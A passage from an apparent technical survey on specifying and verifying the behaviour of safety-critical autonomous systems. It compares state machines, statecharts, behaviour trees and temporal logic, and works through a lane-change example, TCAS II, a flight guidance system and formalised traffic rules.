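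Trees are not necessarily smaller than state machines. By the formulas in the study, a tree with ten actions has about 69 graphical elements, while a state machine with ten states that sends failures to a common selector state has about 54. Each state that needs direct transitions to all the others adds nine more, so two such states make the state machine larger than the tree. A nested state machine that imitates the tree exactly would have about 357. These figures count elements and edits, and they don't show how long programmers take or how many mistakes they make. An earlier study, *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees* (2022), also measured effort by properties of the design, such as the number of edits between two versions.

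Ghzouli and colleagues studied what developers build by searching GitHub for open-source projects that use ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. After filtering out coursework, tutorials and duplicates, they had 2,507 state-machine models from 620 projects and 658 behaviour-tree models from 169. State machines were still more common, but use of the two main behaviour-tree libraries grew almost tenfold between 2018 and 2021. The navigation system of ROS 2 had switched from nested state machines to behaviour trees, and Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving vehicles, had adopted behaviour trees to coordinate its driving scenarios.

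In a sample of 75 state machines and 75 behaviour trees, the state machines had an average of nine states and the trees an average of 26 nodes. These averages are not directly comparable, because about a third of the tree nodes only control the flow of execution. Most models of both kinds were shallow. In both notations, developers mostly reused whole tasks by copying and editing them, so the modularity of trees had not led to a different style of reuse. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026), which combines a survey of practice with a trial of behaviour trees at an automotive company, also concludes that modularity and readability do not come from the notation alone.

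A more serious problem for a specification is that much of a behaviour tree's meaning lies outside the tree. Developers write the leaves in C++ or Python, and the graphical editor does not show that code. A reviewer can therefore approve a leaf labelled "wait for a clear gap" without knowing how the code defines "clear". State machines have the same problem if their guards call undocumented code.

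### Experiments on reading state-based specifications

In the early 2000s, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson tested the readability of state machine notations on 12 graduate students, six from computer science and six from aeronautics (*Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*). The students answered questions about equivalent specifications of aerospace systems in different formats, such as the speed modes of a flight management system, and then ranked the formats.

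One part of the study compared four ways of writing the conditions on a transition: English text, diagrams of logic gates, logical formulas and AND/OR tables. In an AND/OR table, each column is a combination of conditions, and the transition can happen if any column is true. Nine students ranked the tables as the most readable, and seven ranked the formulas as the least readable. Four made errors when editing the formulas, mainly because of mismatched brackets. Leveson's group had helped to develop the tables, but the researchers stressed that they were not trying to prove their own languages better.

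The result for nested states is more worrying. All 12 students said nesting made a specification easier to read, but half of them unknowingly made errors with the nested version that they did not make with the flat one. Large specifications still need nested states, so a reviewer might check important transitions against a flat list that software generates from the statechart.

With so few people, the study can suggest problems but not measure how common they are. Six errors among 12 students are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. The specifications were also small, and the researchers note that a flat layout that works for ten states would be useless for 10^30. *Comparing Comprehensibility of Modelling Languages for Specifying Behavioural Requirements* (2015) reports no significant difference between a notation based on sequences of messages and one based on states,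 but its 22 undergraduates were too few to establish that the two are equally readable.

### Experiments on temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after a speaker at a robotics talk made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic and nobody in the audience, which included experts, pointed it out. They first collected typical errors from 90 students on a logic course, then tested two later classes and a group of researchers who had used the logic before. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, and the researchers also explained their reasoning aloud.

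| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing was harder than reading in every group. The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". Without the □ at the front, the withdrawal rule would apply only to the first step of a run, and a model checker would accept a planner that ignored every later withdrawal. In reading, many students missed that "p until q" requires q to happen. Nine of the 11 students in the last group made this mistake.

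The rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes with ordinary formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already produced many errors. The students all came from one course at one university, and they could not use the tools that would normally help them check what a formula means. Those limits apply less to the researchers, who still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong.

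A reviewer must also judge whether a set of rules is good enough. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well 62 adults could do this with signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical quantities to the usual operators. Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with rules for the blue team, and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could follow the rules.

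Participants answered 45% correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the available specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications: they were right more often than wrong about valid ones, but mostly wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, an error that would let a dangerous specification through a safety review.

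The rules appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and each participant used all three in different cases. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. That group had only 13 people, and the task was new to everyone, so the scores do not predict how a trained safety assessor would perform on a familiar system.

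Readers of Z, an older language based on sets and logic, show a similar pattern. Siu and colleagues report that in a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), students on a specification course recognised the symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Knowing the notation is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can find a fault in what it describes.

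Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers example runs alongside the rules and asking them to choose the valid specification from several instead of approving a single one. Before looking at the formula for the lane change, a reviewer could see a run in which the request disappears just as the gap opens and say what the car should do.

### What researchers use

Two surveys have counted the notations used in research on formal methods for robots. Luckcuck and colleagues covered 63 papers from 2007 to 2018. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and covered 181 papers. Both separate the notation for the system from the notation for its properties.

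| Notation | System, 2019 survey | Properties, 2019 survey | System, 2025 survey | Properties, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machines and similar models | 33 | 0 | 117 | not listed |
| Temporal logic | 0 | 27 | 4 | 111 |
| Set-based languages | 5 | 0 | 4 | 15 |

Of the 111 papers in the last column, 21 used probabilistic versions of temporal logic. Azaiez and colleagues warn against comparing the two surveys directly, because their search was broader and used different sources. Still, both surveys show state machines being used to describe the system and temporal logic to describe its properties.

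The pairing is due in large part to the tools, since model checkers typically take a state machine and a temporal-logic formula as input, and 130 of the 181 papers used model checking. The search terms included model checking, which may have raised its share. Neither survey has a separate category for behaviour trees. The counts therefore show which notations have tools and worked examples, but they are weak evidence of what industry uses or what reviewers understand.

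### Matching the notation to the job

Most safety-critical projects need at least two notations, one for modelling what the system does and one for stating the properties that must hold however the design changes. If the same engineer writes both the model and the properties, a misunderstanding can appear in both and pass every check, so it helps if different people write them.

Reviewers who cannot read logic can work from a controlled form of English. Luckcuck describes FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which translates requirements written as structured sentences into temporal logic. This prevents many of the errors people make when writing formulas. The results of Siu and colleagues suggest that structured sentences alone won't help people notice that a requirement is inadequate.

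The choices below are a starting point, and the reviewer column deserves as much weight as the first.

| Kind of behaviour | Who must review it | Tool support | Notation that suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few modes with complicated conditions, such as the lane change | Driving experts and safety assessors | Model checkers; checks for missing and conflicting rows | Flat state machine, written as a transition table |
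| Many modes that share responses, such as pulling over after a failure | Software and systems engineers | Graphical editors, code generators, and model checkers after translation | Statechart, with a flat list for checking important transitions |
| Many reusable tasks that more urgent ones can interrupt | Robot programmers | Robotics libraries and graphical editors; the code in the leaves needs separate checks | Behaviour tree, below a state machine if modes matter for safety |
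| Several components or vehicles that share data | Formal-methods specialists | Model checkers and proof tools | TLA+, or Event-B for development in stages |
| Duties and prohibitions that apply in every mode | Safety assessors and lawyers, with a logic specialist | Model checkers, runtime monitors and FRET | Temporal-logic rules, each with an English version and example runs |

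## Writing the state machine and checking it for gaps and conflicts

A lane change fits in a table with a few rows, but a whole vehicle or aircraft has many more modes that affect one another, and a flat table of them would be too long for anyone to review. David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, invented statecharts while working on such a system, the avionics of an Israeli fighter aircraft called the Lavi. He began consulting for Israel Aircraft Industries in December 1982 and started working with the avionics engineers some weeks later. They had specified the system's behaviour in two volumes of prose, each 900 to 1,000 pages long.

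In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel recalls asking the engineers what happened when the pilot pressed a particular button. They found the answer in one volume. When he asked whether it still applied with a missile locked on a ground target, they found an exception in the other volume. By the fifth or sixth question they were often unsure and called the air force, and by the eighth or ninth the air force often didn't know either. A programmer working on some minor procedure might eventually have decided the answer without realising it.

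Harel gives another example from a 700-page specification for a chemical plant. An early clause required a message to the operator whenever the system sent a "hot" signal. About 140 pages later, another required the message only if the temperature was also above 600. A third, near the end, required a message at maximum temperature "unless no operator is on the site except when T <600". Harel, who trained as a logician, could not work out whether the third clause agreed with the other two.

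For the Lavi, Harel first tried a notation resembling temporal logic, then structured text about states, which he explained with sketches beside it. The engineers understood the sketches better and used them to discuss the aircraft. Over a few weeks, the sketches gradually replaced the text as the specification.

### What each part of a statechart saves

*Statecharts* (Harel, 1987) extends ordinary state diagrams with nested states, regions that run in parallel, and events that every region can receive.

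When a system is in an outer state, it is in exactly one of the states inside it. An arrow out of the outer state applies to all the inner states, so nesting suits rules such as Harel's "in all airborne states, when yellow handle is pulled seat will be ejected". If the four lane-change states were inside a state called Driving, a single "sensor failure" arrow could lead from Driving to another state, Pulling Over. In Harel's main example, a digital watch, one arrow replaces nine. However, the arrow also applies to inner states that the designer may have forgotten. For example, the car might be in Changing when the sensor fails, so Pulling Over has to work for a car between two lanes.

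An arrow that ends at the edge of Driving doesn't specify which inner state comes next. The designer specifies this with a default entry, a small arrow that has no source state and points to one inner state, here Idle. Every arrow into Driving can then end at its edge, and the designer can later rearrange the inner states without redrawing those arrows.

Sometimes a system should instead resume where it left off. When an alarm stops beeping, Harel's watch returns to the display it was showing before. The returning arrow ends at an H, for history, which selects the inner state that the system visited most recently. If there was no earlier visit, the system enters the default state. A plain H restores the state at only one level of nesting, so the designer uses H* to restore it at every level. Without history, the designer would need a separate beeping state for each display.

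History has to be used carefully in a vehicle. If a remote assistant pauses a car in Waiting, the car can safely resume there because it will check the gap again before moving. But if the car resumes in Changing, it relies on a check made before the pause, and the gap may have closed since then.

Parallel regions save the most drawing. A dashed line divides a state into regions, and the system is in one state from each region at once. If the Driving state has a region with four states for the lane change, another with three for sensor health, and a third with two for the headlights, the designer draws nine states instead of one for each of the 24 combinations.

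Regions communicate by broadcast. One event can trigger transitions in several regions at once, and a transition can produce an event for the others. For example, when the sensor region enters its Failed state, it could broadcast "sensors lost", which would cancel a waiting lane change and switch on the headlights. A designer doesn't have to change the sensor region to add another region that reacts to this event. But no arrow connects the cause to its effects, so a reviewer has to search every region for the event's name.

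### TCAS II and the tables its reviewers could read

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II, or TCAS II, shows pilots nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if one comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it on commercial aircraft with more than 30 seats. Its original 1983 standard mixed English and pseudocode and went through six extensive revisions. The FAA found the system hard to certify without proper requirements, so in 1990 a committee from industry and government began writing them in English.

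At the same time, Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, began a formal specification as an experiment. The committee later abandoned its own version and adopted the group's as the official one, according to *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992). The formal version was about 400 pages long, according to the summary slide *TCAS specification*.

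The group developed the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML) while writing the specification. RSML has nested states and parallel regions like those of statecharts. TCAS II needs them because it must track its own aircraft and every other aircraft nearby. If a model followed 30 aircraft with only 20 states each, their states alone could combine in 20^30 (about 10^39) ways. But a designer can draw the 20 states once and specify 30 copies.

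FAA staff, pilots, airlines and manufacturers of aircraft and TCAS equipment, most of them not software engineers, reviewed the work as it progressed. They rejected conditions written in predicate logic but accepted AND/OR tables, whose columns are alternative combinations of conditions. Leveson and colleagues report that TCAS experts who knew little or nothing about software found errors in the specification.

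In *Making Formal Methods Practical*, Zimmerman, Rodriguez and colleagues use the same kind of table to specify vertical flight control similar to that of the MD-11 airliner. The table below gives the conditions for using the climb target as the aircraft's target altitude. T means a condition must be true, and an asterisk means it doesn't matter.

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
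| Operating procedure is Airmass Ascent | T | T | * | * |
| Operating procedure is Climb InterLev | * | * | T | T |
| Flight phase is Takeoff | T | * | T | * |
| Flight phase is Climb | * | T | * | T |

The first column applies when the procedure is Airmass Ascent and the aircraft is taking off. The whole table is equivalent to a formula with four pairs of conditions, where "and" joins the conditions in each pair and "or" joins the pairs. One such formula is easy enough to read, but Zimmerman and colleagues estimate that the mode logic of a flight management system might take hundreds of pages of formulas.

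Aerospace students who had never built a formal specification wrote this one in about eight person-months. They found reasonable-sized pieces easy to read, but found it difficult or impossible to keep the whole system in mind. Each independently began by writing macros, which are named tables that other tables can refer to. A reviewer can check the definition of a macro such as "Valid Aircraft Speed" once and then read the name wherever it occurs.

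### Removing internal events

RSML originally used internal broadcast events to control the order of calculations. When one part had updated, it broadcast an event that triggered the next part. The writer had to attach every event to the right transition. If one was missing, a later part could keep using an old value, even though every condition in its table was correct.

Leveson came to regard internal events as error-prone and left them out of her group's next language. Heimdahl's group at the University of Minnesota also removed them from its version of RSML, called RSML-e (the "e" refers to the missing events). Whalen and Heimdahl (2000) explain in *Representing the Unknown in Specification Languages* that the conditions determine the order of calculation in RSML-e. Each variable is calculated after any others its rule mentions, and an outer state is calculated before the states inside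 it.

In a car, a lane-change rule that refers to sensor health would automatically use the new sensor state. The writer no longer specifies the update order, which removes a source of error. The method requires that no two variables depend on each other's new values, because then neither could be updated first.

### One diagram, several behaviours

A statechart's exact meaning depends on the rules for executing it, and these rules differ between tools. By 1994 there were at least 20 variants of statecharts. In *UML Vs. Classical Vs. Rhapsody Statecharts*, Crane and Dingel compare three popular ones as they stood in 2005: Harel's classical statecharts, as implemented in the tool Statemate; the state machines of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), an industry standard for software diagrams; and the statecharts of Rhapsody, a tool that generates code from them.

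One of their diagrams ends in a different state under each set of rules. The machine starts in state A with a variable x equal to 0. An event e triggers two transitions, one from the state enclosing A to state D, and one from A itself. The transition from A sets x to 1 and reaches a branch, which leads to B if x is less than 1 and to C otherwise.

- Classical statecharts give priority to the outer transition, so the machine goes to D.
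- UML gives priority to the inner transition and evaluates the branch using the value of x from before the step, so the machine goes to B.
- Rhapsody also gives priority to the inner transition but, in this diagram, evaluates the branch after x has changed, so the machine goes to C.

Apart from the branch symbol, the diagram is valid in all three, so a syntax check would not reveal the difference. Two smaller examples from Crane and Dingel show other differences between the rules.

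| Situation | Classical | UML and Rhapsody |
|---|---|---|
| Two events occur at once in different regions | Both regions change in one step | The machine handles one event, then the other |
| With x = 0, a transition adds 1 to x and sets y to 5 times x | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 1, y = 5 |

Priority could decide what a car does after a failure. Suppose "sensor failure" triggers both an outer arrow from Driving to Pulling Over and an inner arrow from Changing to Finished, which the designer added so that the car would complete its lane change. Under classical rules, the car abandons the change and pulls over. Under Rhapsody's rules, it completes the change. Harel and Kugler explain in *The Rhapsody Semantics of Statecharts* that an event lasts for only one step after the machine receives it. Unless something reports the failure again, the car continues driving with a failed sensor.

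Rhapsody's convention lets an inner state override a general rule, much as a subclass in object-oriented programming can override behaviour it inherits. Giving the outer state priority seems better suited to emergency rules that should apply everywhere. In either tool, the designer can avoid relying on priority by storing the failure as a value and adding "not in Changing" to the guard on the outer arrow. The car then completes the lane change and, because the failure is still stored, pulls over afterwards.

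Event timing causes similar trouble. Rhapsody places events in a queue, and the system may take many steps between creating an event and delivering it. If perception sends "the gap is clear" as an event, the gap may have closed by the time the lane-change machine receives it. In the lane-change example, the machine therefore reads the current value of g at each step.

The tools have continued to differ. In an IBM white paper, Kanai and Abadi describe gaps between Rhapsody 8.0 and UML 2.4.1. For example, Rhapsody did not directly support UML's deferred events. A team that moves a specification to another tool should therefore repeat its example runs there, especially those in which two things happen at once.

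### Two tests for every state

Differences in priority matter only if two transitions can be possible at the same time. Heimdahl and Leveson developed a test for this and another for missing cases, and automated both for RSML. Let G₁ to Gₙ be the guards on the transitions out of a state. The tests are:

1. Coverage: G₁ ∨ G₂ ∨ … ∨ Gₙ is true for every input.
2. Conflict: Gᵢ ∧ Gⱼ is false for every input and every pair of different guards.

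Coverage is one of Leveson's three robustness criteria. The conflict test ensures that no input enables two transitions from the same state. A state with ten transitions has 45 pairs of guards to compare, which is tedious for a person but easy for software. A state that passes both tests has exactly one response to each input, which may be to stay in that state.

The tests revealed unintended nondeterminism in the TCAS II specification, some of it with implications for safety. The specification permitted more than one response to the same situation, so two manufacturers could each follow it correctly and build units that would give a pilot different instructions.

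Such conflicts are hard to see on the page, as the flight control specification shows. Besides the table for the climb target, the target altitude has a second table that selects the cruise level. One of its columns requires only that a macro called "Active Cruise FL Valid" be true, whatever the procedure or flight phase. Both tables could therefore apply during a climb, unless the macro's definition excludes climbs. A reviewer has to look up that definition, whereas software can substitute it automatically.

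Because the tests check one state at a time, they avoid much of the state explosion that affects a search of complete runs. Ten parallel machines with four states each have only 40 states to test. But the tests may report a conflict in a situation that no run ever reaches, and an engineer then has to show that the situation cannot occur.

The Rhapsody tool does not generate code if the same event triggers two unguarded transitions out of the same state. Harel and Kugler note that when the transitions have different guards, it is in general impossible to tell in advance whether both guards could be true at once. If the set of inputs is small, however, someone can check by listing every case.

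The conflict test is meant only for the system's own decisions, because models of other drivers should usually allow several next states. Both tests check only guards, not actions, so a machine that signalled left before every move to the right could pass them.

### The lane-change machine, drafted and repaired

The lane-change example can be tested by hand because three values of r and two of g make only six input combinations. The machine has four states, three of them simple, and starts in Idle with i (the side indicated) and d (the side steered to) both set to None.

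| From | Guard | Action | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | r is Left or Right | set i to r | Waiting |
| Idle | r = None | none | Idle |
| Changing | any input | none | Finished |
| Finished | any input | set i and d to None | Idle |

The machine treats the manoeuvre itself as one step, although a real lane change takes several seconds.

The remaining state is Waiting. A first draft might have two rules:

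- r is None: go to Idle.
- g: go to Changing.

A driving expert would accept both rules when put in plain words: give up if nobody wants the lane change any more, and go when the gap is clear. Listing the six combinations shows how the rules interact.

| Request r | Gap clear (g)? | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Both | Conflict |
| None | No | r is None | Idle |
| Left | Yes | g | Changing |
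| Left | No | Neither | Gap in the rules |
| Right | Yes | g | Changing |
| Right | No | Neither | Gap in the rules |

The conflict occurs when the request disappears while the gap is clear. A tool that checks the rules from top to bottom returns the car to Idle. A tool that may apply either rule could start a lane change that nobody is requesting. Putting the rules in a fixed order would hide the conflict, but only in tools that follow the order.

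The two missing cases are ordinary ones where the car wants to change lane but has to wait. If the tool keeps the machine in its current state whenever no rule applies, the car waits as intended. In TLA+, where the specification lists the permitted steps, the machine would have no next step. The state is called Waiting, so the writer probably assumed the car would wait without an explicit rule.

Three rules remove both faults.

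| From | Guard | Action | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | r = None | set i to None | Idle |
| Waiting | r is Left or Right, and g | set d to r | Changing |
| Waiting | r is Left or Right, and not g | none | Waiting |

The three guards cover every case, because the first holds whenever there is no request and the other two cover the cases with a request, one for each value of g. No two guards conflict, because the first requires a different value of r from the other two, and those two require opposite values of g. Idle also passes both checks, since exactly one of its guards holds for each value of r. Changing and Finished pass because each has a single rule for all inputs.

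### When the gap is unknown

The coverage proof for Waiting assumes that g is either true or false, but a real perception system sometimes cannot tell whether a gap is clear. Adding "unknown" as a third value raises the number of combinations from six to nine, and whether the proof still holds depends on how the language treats unknown values. Whalen and Heimdahl describe a logic, used in the specification language VDM, in which "g or not g" is not necessarily true. The proof fails under that logic.

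Another approach treats any basic condition that contains an undefined value as false. Suppose the designer replaces g with a measured distance and writes two rules, "go if the distance is at least 30 metres" and "stay if the distance is less than 30 metres". If the distance is undefined, both conditions are false and neither rule applies, even though the rules appear to cover every distance.

RSML-e has a value called "undefined", which variables can take at startup, after certain mode changes or when a sensor fails. The writer must check for it before using the variable in a calculation, and a test on the specification ensures that no condition can evaluate to undefined. Whalen and Heimdahl illustrate the danger of using an outdated value with an accident at a chemical reactor. Operators took a computer offline while it was counting the revolutions of a pump that fed the reactor. When the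 computer came back online, it continued from the old count and eventually overfilled the reactor. If the software had marked the count as undefined, it would have had to establish the amount again before continuing.

In the lane-change example, g can only be true or false, so perception must report it as true only when it has established that the gap is clear, and as false otherwise. The car then stays in its lane whenever perception cannot determine whether the gap is clear.

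## Turning requirements and traffic rules into checkable properties

The repaired lane-change machine passes the coverage and conflict tests, but its responses could still be wrong. To find a wrong rule, someone has to state separately what must be true of the machine.

### Two properties for the lane change

Unlike the machine, a property leaves the mechanism open and only excludes certain runs. The first property for the lane change is that the car moves to the side it indicated:

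□(state = Finished → i = d)

In words, whenever the state is Finished, i equals d. The formula refers only to Finished, but it also covers the crossing because the machine doesn't alter i or d between Changing and Finished. If a later version of the machine corrected a wrong indicator halfway across, the property would hold despite the earlier error, so the specifier would have to extend it to Changing.

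A car that always indicated left and steered left would have this property, even when asked to go right. A second property therefore compares the steering with the request. Since r can change at every step, the specifier has to choose when to compare them. Comparing them in Finished would be too late, because the property would fail whenever the request lapsed during the crossing, which does no harm. The moment that matters is the commitment, when the machine goes from Waiting to Changing. For the left side, the property is

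□((state = Waiting ∧ r = Left ∧ ○(state = Changing)) → ○(d = Left)),

and a matching formula covers the right. Linear temporal logic cannot store the value of r at one step and compare it with d at the next, so each side needs its own formula. Neither formula applies to a car that commits with no request at all, but the withdrawal rule from the discussion of notations does.

These properties concern whole runs, including runs in which the request changes while the car is waiting, so reading the transition table row by row won't show whether the machine has them.

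### 281 requirements for a flight guidance system

Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, worked with the University of Minnesota and NASA to try this approach on a realistic flight guidance system. *Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl, 2003), named after the "shall" in English requirements, describes the project. A flight guidance system compares an aircraft's measured position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and computes pitch and roll commands for the pilot and autopilot. The project modelled the part that determines which modes, such as holding a selected heading, are active. The system has a left and a right side, and in most modes only one is active while the other copies its state as a backup. The model was typical in size and complexity but did not describe a product in service.

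The team first wrote the requirements as English sentences in a database. They then built a model in RSML-e, the language without internal events. The model had 41 input variables, 16 small state machines and 29 outputs, and ran to about 160 pages. While building it, they repeatedly had to revise the English requirements. Some sentences were wrong, but more needed reorganising. For example, several combined the conditions for displaying the current modes with those for displaying the guidance cues that the pilot follows. Separating the two sets of conditions made the requirements clearer.

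Software translated the model into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. A few whole-number inputs, such as altitude, made the state space too large to search. The team spent a few hours replacing each comparison that used them, such as whether the altitude exceeded a threshold, with a single true-or-false input. They translated the English requirements by hand into CTL, a branching-time logic in which AG means "in every reachable state" and AX means "in every possible next state". Two patterns were enough for all 281 requirements.

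| Pattern | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Holds in every state | On the active side, the mode display is on exactly when either side's cues are on or the autopilot is engaged | AG(active → (display ↔ (own cues ∨ other cues ∨ autopilot))) |
| Holds across one step | If the cues are off, engaging the autopilot turns them on | AG((¬cues ∧ ¬autopilot) → AX(autopilot → cues)) |

The commitment property for the lane change also follows the second pattern. The team did not need "eventually" or "until", because they did not check liveness and the model completes each change in a single step. A desktop computer of the time verified all 281 properties in under an hour.

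Before that, the model checker had found several errors that simulation had missed. One requirement was that pressing the heading switch selects the Heading Select mode if it is not already selected. The model could violate this because another event in the same step could take precedence over the switch, and because the inactive side ignored the switch. The team kept this behaviour and rewrote the requirement to apply only to the active side and only when no higher-priority event occurred at the same time. They then had to define which events had higher priority.

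Other counterexamples were more serious. In some runs two modes were active at once, or no mode was active when one had to be. Many errors arose when several inputs changed in the same step, for example when the pilot pressed a switch just as the system picked up a navigation signal. On the active side, 21 inputs could change in the same step, which allows about two million combinations. The team ranked the events and made the model act only on the highest-ranked one in each step, except where the order made no difference. After checking the properties again, Miller and colleagues were confident in the result and doubted they could have convinced themselves of its safety any other way.

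CTL could not express every property the team wanted to check. For instance, any two states with different active modes should look different to the pilot, but such states need not be connected in time. This was one reason the team also used PVS, a theorem prover, in which they tried to prove that pressing the flight director switch always turns the cues on or off. The proof failed, which led them to discover that the system ignored the switch if the cues were already on and the aircraft was flying too fast.

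When a property fails, the fault may lie in the model, the formula or the English requirement, and someone has to decide which. Any property will pass if the team weakens it enough, so the 281 successes are only as convincing as the decisions to rewrite requirements. The errors the method found are better evidence that it works, because the team had run the model many times without noticing them.

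The method also took little time once the model existed. Miller, Tribble and colleagues report in the journal version of *Proving the Shalls* that building the model took several weeks, while translating a requirement took a few minutes, as did checking one that was true. Correcting the model after a failure sometimes took much longer. The researchers had built some of the tools themselves and used the same system in earlier studies, so a team new to both would probably need more time.

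### From the German overtaking rule to temporal logic

Unlike the Rockwell Collins team, which could rewrite an unclear requirement, a company that builds self-driving cars cannot change traffic law, which legislators wrote for human drivers. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has formalised parts of it. Rizaldi's Munich doctoral thesis, *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2019), works through a German rule on overtaking. Under the rule, drivers must not endanger anyone behind them when they move to the left lane, must leave enough room at the side, must return to the right lane as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the road user they have overtaken.

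In the first of two steps, codification, Rizaldi chooses basic propositions and uses them to write the rule in linear temporal logic, without yet defining the propositions exactly. Four moments divide the manoeuvre. At t1 the car first touches the line between the lanes, and at t2 it is entirely in the left lane. At t3 it touches the line again on its way back, and at t4 it is entirely in the right lane.

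| Legal requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Do not endanger road users behind | □(begin-overtaking → safe-distance-rear) | From t1 to t2, keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind |
| Leave enough room at the side | None | Legal experts put the distance at 1 metre |
| Return as soon as possible | □(merging ↔ safe-to-return) | Start to return exactly when there is a safe distance to the overtaken vehicle |
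| Do not obstruct the overtaken road user | □(finish-overtaking → safe-distance-rear) | From t3 to t4, keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind |

The second step, concretisation, defines when each proposition is true. Rizaldi represents the car as a rectangle and a lane as the area between two boundary lines. A function takes the rectangle and returns the lanes it occupies, with 0 for the right lane and 1 for the left. At t1 the function starts to return both numbers, which makes "begin-overtaking" true, and at t2 it returns only 1. "Safe-distance-rear" is true when the gap behind the car is larger than a minimum calculated from the vehicles' motion. With these definitions, software can check from a record of positions and speeds whether the car obeyed the formulas.

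Formalisation changes the legal meaning slightly. A motion planner has only positions, speeds and directions to work with, so Rizaldi interprets both "endangered" and "obstructed" as having too little distance. The formulas therefore use the same proposition for both words, although the law presumably uses them for two kinds of harm.

The formula also makes "as soon as possible" stricter. The double arrow requires the car to return once there is room, and only then. Suppose the car has just passed one lorry and a second is 150 metres ahead. A human driver might reasonably stay in the left lane and pass both, but the formula, read literally, requires the car to pull in between them.

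### Vague words

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic codes, requires a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front without specifying a number. Rizaldi mentions an earlier verification project that assumed 5 metres was safe. Even a flawless proof that a car always keeps this distance is weak evidence of safety, since a car at motorway speed covers 5 metres in a fraction of a second.

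Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey several ways to choose numerical limits for traffic rules. Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts and drew on court decisions and the German rule of thumb that the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. Yu and colleagues used records of human driving to determine how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with others. McLachlan and colleagues allowed speeds up to 5% above the limit to match police enforcement. These methods can give different limits because courts, drivers and the police apply different standards.

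A formal rule can also leave part of a vague word undefined. German law says the distance to the vehicle in front must "generally" be large enough, which allows exceptions for convoys and for traffic that is just starting to move. In work published in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), legal experts defined the rule's terms, and researchers wrote two versions of the rule. One is true only if the car has certainly complied, and the other only if it has certainly broken the rule. Under the second version, for example, a short gap can be a violation if neither vehicle is in a convoy and the car is travelling faster than 10 metres per second. When neither version is true, a person has to judge.

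### Exceptions and missing facts

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) writes each rule in the form □(premise → conclusion) and puts exceptions in the premise. "Never cross a solid line" becomes "always, if the line is solid and no exception applies, do not cross it". Manas and colleagues describe a system that keeps exceptions in a separate layer, such as permission to cross a solid line carefully to get past a stalled vehicle. The system can then record whether the car broke the basic rule and, if so, which exception justified it.

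An exception is only usable if the car can tell when it applies. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, formalised the Vienna Convention's ban on overtaking on the right, which does not apply in congested traffic. Their propositions are b, r and f, meaning that the car is behind the other vehicle, to its right or in front of it:

¬congested → □¬(b ∧ ○(b U r U f))

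The formula forbids any run in which the car starts behind the other vehicle, moves to its right and ends up in front, however long each stage takes. The model contains no speeds, so another part of the software has to determine whether traffic is congested, perhaps by testing whether all the other vehicles are below a certain speed. Someone again has to choose that threshold. The congestion condition is also outside the scope of "always", so the formula checks it only at the start of the run. That hardly matters for the four-second plans that Esterle and colleagues checked, but over a whole journey the formula would allow a car that set out in congestion to keep overtaking on the right after the traffic had cleared.

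Esterle and colleagues point out that checking each short plan separately can miss a violation. A car could make a plan that only moves it into the right lane, which is legal. Its next plan could start with the car beside another vehicle, then pass that vehicle and move back to the left. Neither plan contains the whole forbidden sequence, but the car has overtaken on the right. The check therefore has to include what the car did before the current plan began.

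Their two rules about pedestrian crossings lose some of the original meaning. The convention prohibits overtaking a vehicle that is slowing down or waiting at a crossing. The formula prohibits overtaking any vehicle directly in front of a crossing, because the model does not represent slowing down. This is stricter than the law, so a car that follows the formula also obeys the original rule. The other rule requires drivers to stop for pedestrians who are using a crossing or intend to use it. The formula requires that the car never be on the crossing in front of a pedestrian. It omits intention because the model represents only positions.

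Any such translation also applies only in one jurisdiction. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) compares British rules, which prohibit turning at a red light, with American ones, which can allow it. A car that moves between the two countries needs a different set of formulas for each. Manas and colleagues write that most research has formalised only a subset of the rules, such as those for motorways, and call encoding the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction daunting.

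### Ranking rules that conflict

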